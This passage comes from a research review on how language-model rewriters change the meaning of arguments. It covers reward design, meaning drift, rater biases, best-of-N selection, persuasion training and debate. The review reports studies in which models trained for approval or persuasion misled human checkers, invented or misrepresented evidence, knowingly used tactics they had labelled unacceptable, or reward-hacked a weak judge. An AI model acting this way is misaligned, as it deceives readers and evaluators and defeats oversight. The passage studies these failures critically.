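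One of the published rewrites shows how this can happen. The original claim is that Christians should test religious ideas by looking for support in scripture and, even if they find some, checking whether other passages agree. After reward training, Llama 2 wrote that Christians should do thorough research to validate "their religious beliefs regarding specific issues, such as the environment". The original doesn't mention the environment. It also covers religious ideas in general, while the rewrite is about specific issues, so the rewrite could be true even if belief in the Trinity, for example, needed no testing. Wang and colleagues present this as an example of replacing broad concepts with more precise descriptions.

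This rewrite also scores highest on their own measure for complex edits, which compares the passage that the human editor changed with every five-word stretch of the rewrite and keeps the best match. The rewrite with the environment scores 0.603, the supervised model's version 0.497 and the unchanged original 0.488. Because only the best match counts, anything else a rewrite adds doesn't lower its score.

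The example that opens the paper has a similar problem. The original claim is that competition makes gender stereotypes in advertising more varied, whereas social norms alone would pass on a single idea of gender. In the reward-trained Mistral model's version, advertisers go beyond social norms and challenge "traditional gaming stereotypes". "Gaming" is presumably a mistake for "gender", but even with that corrected, the rewrite has advertisers opposing the stereotypes rather than making them more varied.

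### Trading meaning for appropriateness

Wang and colleagues modelled their approach on a system for longer texts. *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues, 2024) describes that system, which rewrites arguments to make them more appropriate for a debate. An argument counts as inappropriate if it stirs up excessive emotion, doesn't take the issue or other people's views seriously, or is hard to understand. No one had a large collection of such arguments paired with good rewrites, which supervised fine-tuning would have needed, so Ziegenbein and colleagues trained the system with rewards instead.

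The researchers started from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and used the reward

*r* = *w* · appropriateness + (1 − *w*) · similarity,

again with a penalty for leaving the starting model. A classifier trained on human labels supplies the appropriateness score. Similarity is BERTScore, which matches each word of one text with the closest word in the other, taking context into account, and gives identical texts a score of 1.

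The researchers trained four versions of the model, with appropriateness weights of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. They also paid five native English speakers to rewrite the 225 test arguments. Other native speakers then rated all the rewrites from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. The researchers used these comparisons to rank the six rewrites of each argument.

| Rewriter | Judged appropriate by classifier | BERTScore | Appropriateness, human | Meaning, human | Mean rank (1–6) |
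|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no reward training | 62% | 0.620 | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| *w* = 0.4 | 37% | 0.808 | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| *w* = 0.5 | 83% | 0.471 | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| *w* = 0.6 | 93% | 0.359 | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| *w* = 1 | 96% | 0.253 | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Human writers | 77% | 0.391 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

Among the four trained models, each increase in the weight on appropriateness made the rewritten arguments more appropriate but less faithful to the original meaning, according to both the automatic scores and the raters. Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 abruptly shifted the model from light editing to nearly replacing the text. The share of appropriate arguments rose from 37% to 83%, while BERTScore fell from 0.808 to 0.471. A developer who wants a result in between therefore has little room to adjust.

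BERTScore is also an imperfect measure of how well a rewrite preserves meaning. The human versions had a lower BERTScore than those from the model with equal weights (0.391 against 0.471), yet raters thought the human versions preserved the meaning slightly better (3.48 against 3.38).

The raters most often favoured the model with no reward for similarity. They ranked it first for 45% of the arguments, compared with 20% for the human writers, even though it had the lowest rating for meaning. Unlike ChatGPT in the clarity experiment, these raters saw the original argument. Their instructions asked them to act as moderators and listed preserving the meaning as a feature of a good rewrite. Ziegenbein and colleagues point out that this tested only the reader's view, and the writer might see the rewrite differently.

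Some of the published rewrites make claims that the original writer certainly didn't make. One person argued against abortion, even after rape, because the child isn't to blame. The model with *w* = 0.6 rewrote this as "Every woman has the right to make this decision for herself". In a debate on whether television is better than books, another person wrote that only television brings live news. The same model rewrote this to say that computers are more versatile than televisions.

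Some raters complained that rewrites reversed or neutralised the stance, either by changing a single word such as "not" or by adding counterarguments. The researchers describe these cases as rare, though more common with short arguments. This is a loose estimate, because they read only some of the raters' voluntary comments.

Part of the drift in meaning comes from the goal of making claims more appropriate. The definition of appropriateness includes openness to other people's arguments, so a rewrite can score higher by conceding something to the other side. The writer who said there should be no argument about abortion loses points for that, and a model can recover them by making the writer sound less certain. Alpaca is obsolete, but the same reward would also favor such changes in a stronger model.

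### A weighted sum and a minimum requirement

Both rewards add quality and similarity together, which means that enough of one can always compensate for a lack of the other. The alternative is to set a minimum similarity that every rewrite must reach before its quality counts at all:

*r* = clarity gain if similarity ≥ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a rewriter produces three versions of a claim, with the made-up scores below. The weighted sum gives clarity gain and similarity a weight of 0.5 each, and the minimum similarity *t* is 0.80.

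| Version | Clarity gain | Similarity | Weighted sum | With the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged claim | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Light edit | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Bold rewrite | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The weighted sum favours the bold rewrite because its 0.40 lead in clarity outweighs its 0.32 deficit in similarity. The minimum gives the bold rewrite a reward of zero, so the light edit wins.

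A larger weight on similarity only partly fixes the weighted sum. Above a weight of about 0.56, the light edit beats this particular bold rewrite, but a bold rewrite with the same similarity and a clarity gain of 0.80 would still win until the weight reaches 0.65. The weight has to exceed 5/7, or about 0.71, to rule out every rewrite with a similarity of 0.60, even one with the maximum gain of 1. The light edit ties with the unchanged claim at that same weight, so any weight high enough to rule out all the bold rewrites would also teach the model to leave the claim alone.

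A threshold works as a minimum only if failing it can't be offset elsewhere. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a model to rewrite test sentences so that translation software handles them badly. Their reward includes a similarity threshold of 0.70, but only as one term in a weighted sum. Passing it adds 0.4 points and failing it subtracts 0.4, a difference of 0.8. The main term is five times the fall in estimated translation quality, so an extra fall of 0.16 offsets failing the threshold. A fall of that size seems achievable, since the trained model lowered average quality by 0.15, from 0.63 to 0.48.

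Zogaj and colleagues included the similarity term to keep the model from producing degenerate text; preserving meaning wasn't a main goal. They first tried a reward that kept rising as similarity approached 1, but the model made minimal edits and training collapsed earlier than it did with the threshold. Even with the threshold, training eventually collapsed. Late in training, the most frequent word pair in the output was "high high", with 1,965 occurrences, so they used an earlier version of the model.

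Some evidence from other tasks suggests that making one reward conditional on another works better than weighting them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of training with several rewards at once, found that if one goal is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights are. Giving the easy reward only once the harder one had passed a threshold led to better results on the harder goal than increasing its weight did. The tasks were tool use, mathematics and programming. In rewriting, similarity is the easy goal, since copying the claim gives a perfect score, so a minimum similarity reverses GDPO's condition and makes the harder reward depend on the easier one. It still prevents a model from earning the harder reward by letting similarity fall below the minimum, but GDPO's experiments don't show how well a rewriter would learn under it.

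A minimum also gives no extra reward for similarity above the threshold, so a version with a similarity of 0.81 and a clarity gain of 0.30 would score higher than the light edit in the example. It also can't prevent changes that the similarity score fails to detect. Adding "never" to the cell phone claim left a word-count similarity of 0.91, well above the 0.80 minimum.

### Edits that must each pass

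Two years after the Alpaca system, *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) applied minimum requirements to the same task. Its model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, returns a list of suggested edits instead of a new argument. Each suggestion contains a passage to replace, the replacement and a reason, and the argument's author can accept or reject each one separately.

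During training, every edit has to pass three tests:

- Similarity: the cosine between the sentence before and after the edit must be above 0.6757. The researchers chose this value so that about 99% of the human edits in IteraTeR, a collection of revisions from Wikipedia, Wikinews and scientific preprints, would pass.
- Fluency: a classifier must find the edited sentence at least as grammatical as before.
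- Pattern: the sequence of words kept, deleted, added and replaced must look like something a human editor would do. A small language model trained on such sequences makes this decision.

The reward is then

*R* = 0.5 · appropriateness of the argument with only the passing edits applied + 0.5 · share of edits that pass.

The reward is still a weighted sum, but preserving meaning works as a minimum requirement. Training ignores failed edits when scoring the argument's appropriateness, so an edit that makes the argument more polite by replacing what it says brings no benefit and lowers the second term of the sum.

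The similarity threshold is quite lenient. IteraTeR includes edits that its creators labelled as changing the meaning, and Ziegenbein and colleagues don't mention excluding these edits when they set the threshold. If they kept them, edits that changed the meaning helped determine how much change the threshold allows.

To see what each test contributed, they trained versions of the model with some of the tests removed. The figures below cover every edit each model suggested, whether or not it passed.

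| Reward | Arguments made appropriate | BERTScore, whole argument | Edits passing the similarity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted model) | 0.404 | 0.707 | 82% |
| Appropriateness alone | 0.898 | 0.326 | 66% |
| With similarity test only | 0.773 | 0.376 | 95% |
| With all tests except fluency | 0.760 | 0.406 | 95% |
| With all tests except similarity | 0.667 | 0.545 | 70% |
| Full reward | 0.422 | 0.742 | 92% |

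With appropriateness as the only reward, the model fixed 90% of the arguments but preserved little of their content. With the full reward, it fixed only 42% but preserved more of the content, with a BERTScore of 0.742. Both results were only slightly better than the prompted model's. The edits themselves improved more clearly, with the share that passed all three tests rising from 54% to 67%.

The third row shows the risk of testing edits separately. With the similarity test alone, 95% of the edits passed, yet the similarity of the whole argument was 0.376, hardly more than with no test. The large gain came from adding the fluency test to the other two, which raised the similarity from 0.406 to 0.742. One possible reason is that a model can rebuild a sentence through several edits that are each close to the original but make sense only together. The fluency test rejects these because each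 edit has to produce a grammatical sentence by itself.

Human raters agreed that the edits stayed close to the original. Three native English speakers rated 200 suggestions from three models. Suggestions from the model trained with the full reward averaged 4.41 out of 5 for similarity, against 3.13 for the 2024 model with equal weights. But the untrained Llama 3.1, prompted to suggest edits in the same format, got 4.29, so most of the gap isn't due to the new reward. The new system's advantage over untrained Llama was statistically significant only for fluency.

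Some bad edits still got through. One person wrote that some children "don't understand anything expect physical education", with "expect" a typo for "except". The trained model added "may" and changed the claim to say that they may not understand "the value of expect physical education". This appears to reverse the original meaning, which was that physical education is the only thing these children understand.

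### Eleven rounds of editing

The model fixed only 42% of the arguments, so Ziegenbein and colleagues fed the edited arguments back into it and repeated this until the share of appropriate arguments stopped rising, which took eleven rounds. In each round, they applied only the edits that passed all three tests.

| Round | Passing edits | Edits passing similarity | Edits passing fluency | BERTScore, whole argument | Arguments made appropriate |
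|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,221 | 92% | 76% | 0.742 | 0.422 |
| 2 | 812 | 87% | 68% | 0.688 | 0.467 |
| 4 | 528 | 86% | 58% | 0.617 | 0.564 |
| 6 | 475 | 85% | 55% | 0.568 | 0.613 |
| 8 | 370 | 85% | 49% | 0.539 | 0.653 |
| 11 | 325 | 85% | 45% | 0.499 | 0.662 |

Single edits stayed about as close to their sentences as before, and the share passing the similarity test fell only from 92% to 85%. But the similarity of the whole argument to the original fell from 0.742 to 0.499. The model made nearly 6,000 passing edits to 225 arguments over the eleven rounds, or about 27 each, and the small changes added up. Ziegenbein and colleagues call this "meaning drift" and conclude that repeated editing pushes arguments towards a generic kind of appropriateness at the expense of what their authors meant.

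The trade-off was particularly poor in the later rounds. From round 8 to round 11, the share of appropriate arguments rose by less than one percentage point, while BERTScore fell by another 0.040.

Raters nevertheless liked the final version best. Three native speakers compared the revisions of 100 arguments in pairs, and the final version, produced after eleven rounds, came first in 82% of the comparisons. The version after one round came first in 9%, the prompted Llama in 8% and the 2024 model in 1%.

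This doesn't show that the final versions kept the authors' meaning. The researchers say the raters were asked about "overall quality", and the appendix describes the task as comparing the edited arguments. The text of the paper doesn't state whether the raters also saw the original, as raters did in the 2024 study. If they didn't, they couldn't tell whether an argument had changed. The separate similarity ratings covered single edits, and the paper reports no human rating of how well the arguments kept their meaning after eleven rounds.

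The tests did not detect the drift because each one compared a single edit with the sentence as it stood at the start of that round, never with the first version. For example, deleting "most", "vaccinated" or "probably" from "Most vaccinated adults can probably skip the test" is a small edit, but deleting all three leaves "Adults can skip the test".

Setting a minimum cosine similarity for each round guarantees little about the similarity after several rounds. A cosine of 0.6757 corresponds to an angle of 47.5 degrees between two embeddings, so two rounds of changes in the same direction could add up to 95 degrees. The cosine would then be slightly below zero, meaning that the embeddings show no similarity between the texts. This is a worst case, because real edits don't all move the embedding in the same direction. But to guarantee a similarity of 0.6757 after eleven rounds, each round would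 have to stay within about 4.3 degrees, a cosine of 0.997, and hardly any useful edit would pass.

A simpler remedy would be to compare the whole argument with the author's original after every round and stop when the similarity falls below the minimum. Ziegenbein and colleagues didn't try this. It would limit the total drift that the embeddings can detect, though a single added "not" could still be missed. The same check makes sense for any chain of rewrites, including those by general-purpose models.

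## Why raters and audiences reward a claim that has changed

People and models that judge rewrites often prefer the ones that have drifted furthest from the original claim, as the raters did with the arguments that had gone through eleven rounds of editing. Even careful judges can do this, because a rewrite that drops a hedge or adds an example can be a better sentence than the original, and most evaluations give them little reason to penalize the change. This preference has at least four causes, which call for different remedies.

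### Four causes

Raters often don't see the original claim. ChatGPT, for instance, compared the clarified claims with human revisions but not with the claims that both came from. Even a careful rater can't tell from a clear sentence like "Drinking coffee makes people live longer" that the original claimed only that coffee drinkers live longer. Researchers can fix this by showing raters the original, but the audience of a speech or an advert will still get only the rewrite.

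Other raters see both texts but judge only quality. The two researchers who checked 315 Kialo revisions recorded only whether each edit had improved the claim, so they had nowhere to note a deleted "may". Raters can record such a change if they are also asked about meaning, but the rewrite is penalised only if that answer counts towards the result. In the 2024 study of inappropriate arguments, raters gave the model with no similarity reward the lowest marks for preserving meaning and still ranked it first most often.

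Developers usually rely on a similarity score to protect the meaning, and such scores hardly move when one small word changes. In the five-word claim about cell phones, one added word left a word-count similarity of 0.91, and longer claims hide such a change even better. For a claim of *n* different words, the similarity is

√( *n* / (*n* + 1) ),

which is 0.98 for twenty words and 0.99 for forty. Deleting "some" from a claim of 21 different words also leaves a similarity of 0.98. Neural embeddings weigh words differently, so this is only a rough guide to them. Judge models can miss such changes as well, as tests with planted changes show.

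Finally, raters and audiences take detail and confidence as signs of quality, whether or not the author meant them. Developers train reward models to predict which of two texts people will prefer. All the reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A rewriter trained with such a model can score higher by deleting "may", even when the author's evidence is weak.

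An extra clause can also make raters score a sentence higher. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied a sentence pattern common in AI-written text and found that all four reward models scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it. Human raters favoured the construction too, though the effects were modest. Such a clause can add a commitment. Adding "rather than Latin" to "Schools should teach coding" rules out teaching both, which the original claim allowed.

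Language models also tend to write in ways that fit common ideas of a good argument. *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compared replies by people and by three models on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The models' counter-arguments were closer to textbook quality, being cogent, justified and explicitly respectful. A rater who looks for those features will probably reward them even in a rewrite of a blunt claim that its author never justified.

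Raters don't always prefer confidence. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined GPT-4V's ratings of answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three AI reviewers scored rewritten versions of 504 research papers. Adding hedges to confident versions lowered the scores, but so did adding boosters (words that express certainty) to hedged versions. Perhaps the reviewers disliked a mixture of the two styles. The direction of the preference depends on the rater and the kind of text, not on how sure the author was, so following it can make a claim stronger or weaker than the author meant.

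### Why stronger selection makes it worse

A rater's small bias towards rewrites that change a claim's meaning becomes a large one when a system picks the best of many candidates. Suppose 20 of every 100 rewrites change the meaning, and a quality classifier gives its top mark to 4 of those 20 and 4 of the 80 faithful rewrites. The system picks at random among the candidates with a top mark, or among all of them if none has one.

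| Candidates | Winner has changed the meaning | Winner has changed the meaning and has a top mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 36% | 28% |
| 20 | 44% | 41% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |

The rewriter and the classifier are the same in every row. The system rarely returns a changed claim with a top mark when it has one candidate, but it does so half the time when it has 100. Those marks are too high for someone who wanted the original claim in better words.

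Statisticians call the general effect the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. The candidate with the highest score usually owes part of its lead to error in the score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement, which in its simplest form is

(1 − *h*²) · *σ* · *M*<sub>N</sub>.

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in worth. *M*<sub>N</sub> is the average maximum of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution. If *σ* is 1 and half of the variance is error, the overstatement is 0.77 with ten candidates and 1.25 with a hundred. The overstatement grows slowly with *N* because *M*<sub>N</sub> never exceeds √(2 ln *N*), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyze the same kind of selection.

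In this model, though, the winner's real worth also rises with the number of candidates, by *h*² · *σ* · *M*<sub>N</sub>. If a classifier's errors were purely random, generating more candidates would still help, and the main harm would be overestimating how good the winner is. Selection does more damage in rewriting because the errors systematically favour particular changes, such as an added conclusion.

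Whether more candidates help or hurt therefore depends on which kind of rewrite gets the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that, for problems with checkable solutions, accuracy eventually falls as the number of candidates grows if wrong answers dominate the highest scores. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, and selection made the results worse beyond 16 candidates. The argument quality classifier in the first claim optimisation system makes mistakes about as often, but that system used only ten candidates and had a different task, so the threshold of 16 doesn't carry over directly.

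Reward training is more likely than selection to find a rare trick that earns a high score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of selection finding one depends on how often the model produces it and how many candidates there are. If one rewrite in a thousand contains an overrated trick, a set of ten candidates will include it about 1% of the time. A training run with 3.2 million rewrites would include it about 3,200 times even if its frequency stayed the same, and each high reward makes it more common.

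### Training for approval and persuasion

Several experiments have rewarded models for winning people over and then counted the errors. None used a claim optimisation system, and they counted different things as errors.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. Then 35 people had three minutes to check each answer against the passage, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. After training, approval of the answers rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward, and approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The share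 of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

These small models are now mainly of historical interest. Wen and colleagues measured correctness against an answer key, not fidelity to an author's claim. Their result still shows that giving raters the source may not be enough if they lack time to check it. But the passages were about 5,000 tokens long, and a rater can compare two versions of a single claim in seconds.

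Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested selecting chatbot replies for persuasiveness in a study with 76,977 UK adults. Participants discussed a political issue with a chatbot and rated their agreement with a position before and after. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one it scored as most persuasive.

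With open Llama models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The gain in persuasion was smaller for commercial models, at 0.63 points. The selected replies from the open models also contained 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. Across the prompting strategies in the study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

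The reward probably favoured detail, and some of the added detail was wrong. The first claim optimisation system similarly made claims more specific far more often than human editors did. Falsehood in itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

Training models to imitate persuasive text had different effects from selection. Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned the open models on about 9,000 successful conversations, which made the models' claims 4.89 points more accurate but not significantly more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), however, fine-tuning on persuasive arguments made models more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training on preferences added nothing.

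Hackenburg and colleagues measured factual accuracy, not fidelity. Their chatbots had a position to defend but no author's text to preserve. An accurate rewrite can still be unfaithful, for example when it adds a true statistic to a claim, and a faithful rewrite repeats any mistakes the author made.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to measuring fidelity, because their models worked from source texts. Two eight-billion-parameter models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles, with prompts that told them to stay faithful to the source. Each model wrote two versions per source, and 20 simulated people played by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second variant, the model also learned to predict the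 simulated people's comments. GPT-4o then checked new texts for problems, and the table shows the results for the second variant.

| Problem found by GPT-4o | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitch | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Speech with numbers not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Speech with populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
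| Post with numbers not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Post encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, mostly from low levels and by small amounts. El and Zou describe the added numbers as disinformation, but the check only tested whether a text contained numbers that the source lacked. This narrow test of fidelity would flag a true number from elsewhere but miss a deleted "may". In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, while the trained model's post said that the attack killed 80. The article's wording allows for 80 deaths, but also for 78, which the post's wording excludes.

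The pattern was weaker when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar traits instead of with short biographies. Populist language and misleading pitches still increased, but the rate of added numbers in speeches did not change on average.

Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 choices (56%). They chose which of two pitches made them more likely to buy, a question they could answer without checking the product description. The choices came from only 38 people, and El and Zou's significance test treats all 925 as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

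*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence from a separate experiment, a persuasion game based on records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. One model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and another played a juror. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting. With jurors who started at 0.10, training a four-billion-parameter prosecutor increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86. Invented claims increased from about one per game to more than six.

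Wei and colleagues distinguish inventing evidence from misrepresenting evidence on the list. Misrepresentation is closer to what a rewriter does when it turns "may" into "will", and it became much more common. Both tactics were among those most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. So were some honest ones, such as appeals to logic, but the reward didn't depend on whether a tactic was honest.

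Defining the acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt reduced the unacceptable ones at first, but the effect faded during training. The model sometimes identified a tactic as unacceptable in its written reasoning and used it anyway. Training the model to recognise invented claims made it almost perfect at doing so, but it still used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

Penalties in the reward worked better. Subtracting 0.3 for each unacceptable tactic cut their number by more than half but considerably reduced persuasion, and distortions were harder to remove than coercive language. The same model played the juror, applied the penalties and counted the tactics afterwards, so part of the improvement could be distortions it failed to detect. This experiment comes closest of these to measuring meaning drift, though it measures fidelity to a trial record rather than to an author's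 claim.

### What an opponent adds

Rewarding a model for convincing a judge can also make the judge more accurate, if a second model argues the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave language models a science fiction story, which the judge couldn't read, and a question with two possible answers. In a debate, two copies of a model argued for different answers. In the comparison condition, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. For the figures below, the models wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive.

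| Judge | Accuracy with no arguments | With a lone advocate | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how strongly they selected for persuasion. With language models as judges, stronger selection made the judge less accurate when it heard one advocate but more accurate when it heard two debaters. More persuasive debaters also had a larger advantage when they argued for the right answer. With lone persuaders, the advantage of arguing for the truth may instead be shrinking. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), true claims had a smaller persuasive advantage over false ones when language models argued for them than when humans did, and the study suggests that the advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

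In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found a similar contrast when they trained models instead of selecting arguments. Training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training lone advocates brought no gain. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story and the lone advocates quoted 70% fewer, though the second figure varied a lot. The debaters' success also carried over to a new judge, whereas the advocates seemed to have learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they had trained against.

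Most of the benefit of debate came from showing the judge the case for both answers, and rebuttal added surprisingly little. The judge was right 68% of the time when it saw only one advocate's case. Averaging its verdicts on two separate advocates, one for each answer, raised this to 72%, and showing it both cases together raised it to 75%. A full debate, in which each side could also respond to the other, reached 77%.

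A claim rewriter is in the position of the lone advocate, because it presents one version and no one argues for the original wording. It can delete a qualifier without anyone pointing this out, and the judge has no competing text that shows what was lost.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Their software compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches, and they told the judge to trust only those. They note that without this check, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story.

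More recent evidence suggests that an opponent can help even without verified quotations, at least when the judges are human. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone advocate barely changed it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

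An opponent can also learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic that argued against each solution, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed high for much longer. But when the critic had no word limit, it wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this.

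These debate experiments counted right answers and didn't measure how faithfully the debaters reported their sources. An exact-match check on quotations would catch only some distortions. Suppose that in a story, the captain "may have sold the ship". A debater who quotes this as "has sold the ship" fails the check. A debater who quotes only "sold the ship" passes, because those exact words are in the story, and the check doesn't cover a debater who writes, without quotation marks, that the captain sold it.

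The opponent, who has the story and wants to win, is responsible for catching those changes. In one debate that Arnesen and colleagues print, the debaters disagree about why a family is travelling through space. One accurately quotes a character who says they can have all the babies they want, and presents this as a sign of missionary colonisation. The quotation doesn't mention a mission, and the other debater objects that it is only about having children. An opponent has less reason to object when a rewording doesn't affect which answer wins. Rebuttals also made little difference to the verdicts, so the judge might ignore a correct objection.

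Such an opponent would have an easier task with claim rewriting, because the original and the rewrite are both short. The opponent could quote the exact words that differ and describe a situation where one version is true and the other is false. The judge could quickly check the quotations. None of these experiments tried this.

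## How far current language models change the arguments they rewrite

Anyone can now ask a general-purpose chat model to improve an argument, without training a model for the task. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 examined whether this kind of rewriting changes what arguments mean. Three found that models often change the position a text takes, sometimes to the opposite one. The fourth concluded that the meaning stays the same. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured meaning, and only some of the change they measured affects what an author is committed to.

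### Essays on self-driving cars

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with human editing. It uses ArgRewrite, a collection of essays for or against self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The paper compares these revisions with those that GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku produced from the same drafts and comments.

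The study tested five kinds of edit, with and without the expert's comments. Two of these, completing the essay and expanding on its ideas, require new content, so they can't show whether a model preserves meaning. The other three were a general revision, a "minimal" edit and a grammar revision.

The "minimal" edit is misnamed, because its prompt tells the model to rewrite the essay and "keep to a similar word count" without asking for few changes. The models replaced much of the vocabulary. On a measure of the difference in word frequencies between two texts, where 0 means no difference, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 against their drafts. The models' "minimal" edits averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 when they had the expert's comments, more than Claude's general revisions (0.48). The finding that models make large changes even when asked for minimal edits therefore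 mostly shows that they follow an instruction to rewrite.

The grammar prompt is a fairer test, but Claude still made changes to one student's argument that had nothing to do with grammar. The student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the reason now contradicts the conclusion. Claude also dropped "perhaps" and added that the tension of the transition would last until production costs came down.

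General revisions could change a claim more subtly. One student listed arguments on both sides, including the learning curve and lost profits in other industries, and concluded that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. GPT-5 mini cut the list of objections and added that continued investment and deployment was "the responsible course". Someone can believe that the benefits are larger and still want to wait, so the rewrite commits the student to more than the draft did.

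Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, used some of the same essays but reached the opposite conclusion, that the models made the arguments more focused and did not change them semantically. They asked six open models to improve the ArgRewrite essays, a second collection of student essays and a set of very short argumentative texts in English and German. They then compared the originals and rewrites on 57 automatic measures, concentrating on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

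Their measures can't support the second part of that conclusion. The ones they class as semantic are a text's sentiment, a score for its grammar, focus and coherence, and the shape of its rhetorical structure. None of them measures whether the two versions make the same claims. A rewrite that swaps the drawbacks and the benefits can be as fluent and positive as the original and have the same structure. Huber and Niklaus also read ten rewrites from each dataset and saw no significant semantic changes. But they did notice that when an author had cited references, Llama sometimes invented more, which commits the author to evidence that doesn't exist.

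In the ArgRewrite essays, Llama merged sentences between five and eight times per essay but added or deleted less than one sentence on average. After the rewriting, a classifier recognised five to nine fewer sentences as premises. Some of the missing premises probably survive inside merged sentences, though a model can also drop a qualifier when it merges sentences.

Long texts became 5% to 37% shorter on average, while very short ones grew by about 40%. These short texts have about four sentences, so they are the closest in length to a debate claim. The first claim optimisation system similarly added details to claims far more often than it removed them.

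Huber and Niklaus also criticise Llama for leaving a weak argument alone. A student had worried that GPS errors could send a self-driving car down a flight of stairs, and the model neither explained nor removed the point. This seems right for a rewriter that is supposed to preserve an author's meaning.

### What a shift in embeddings can show

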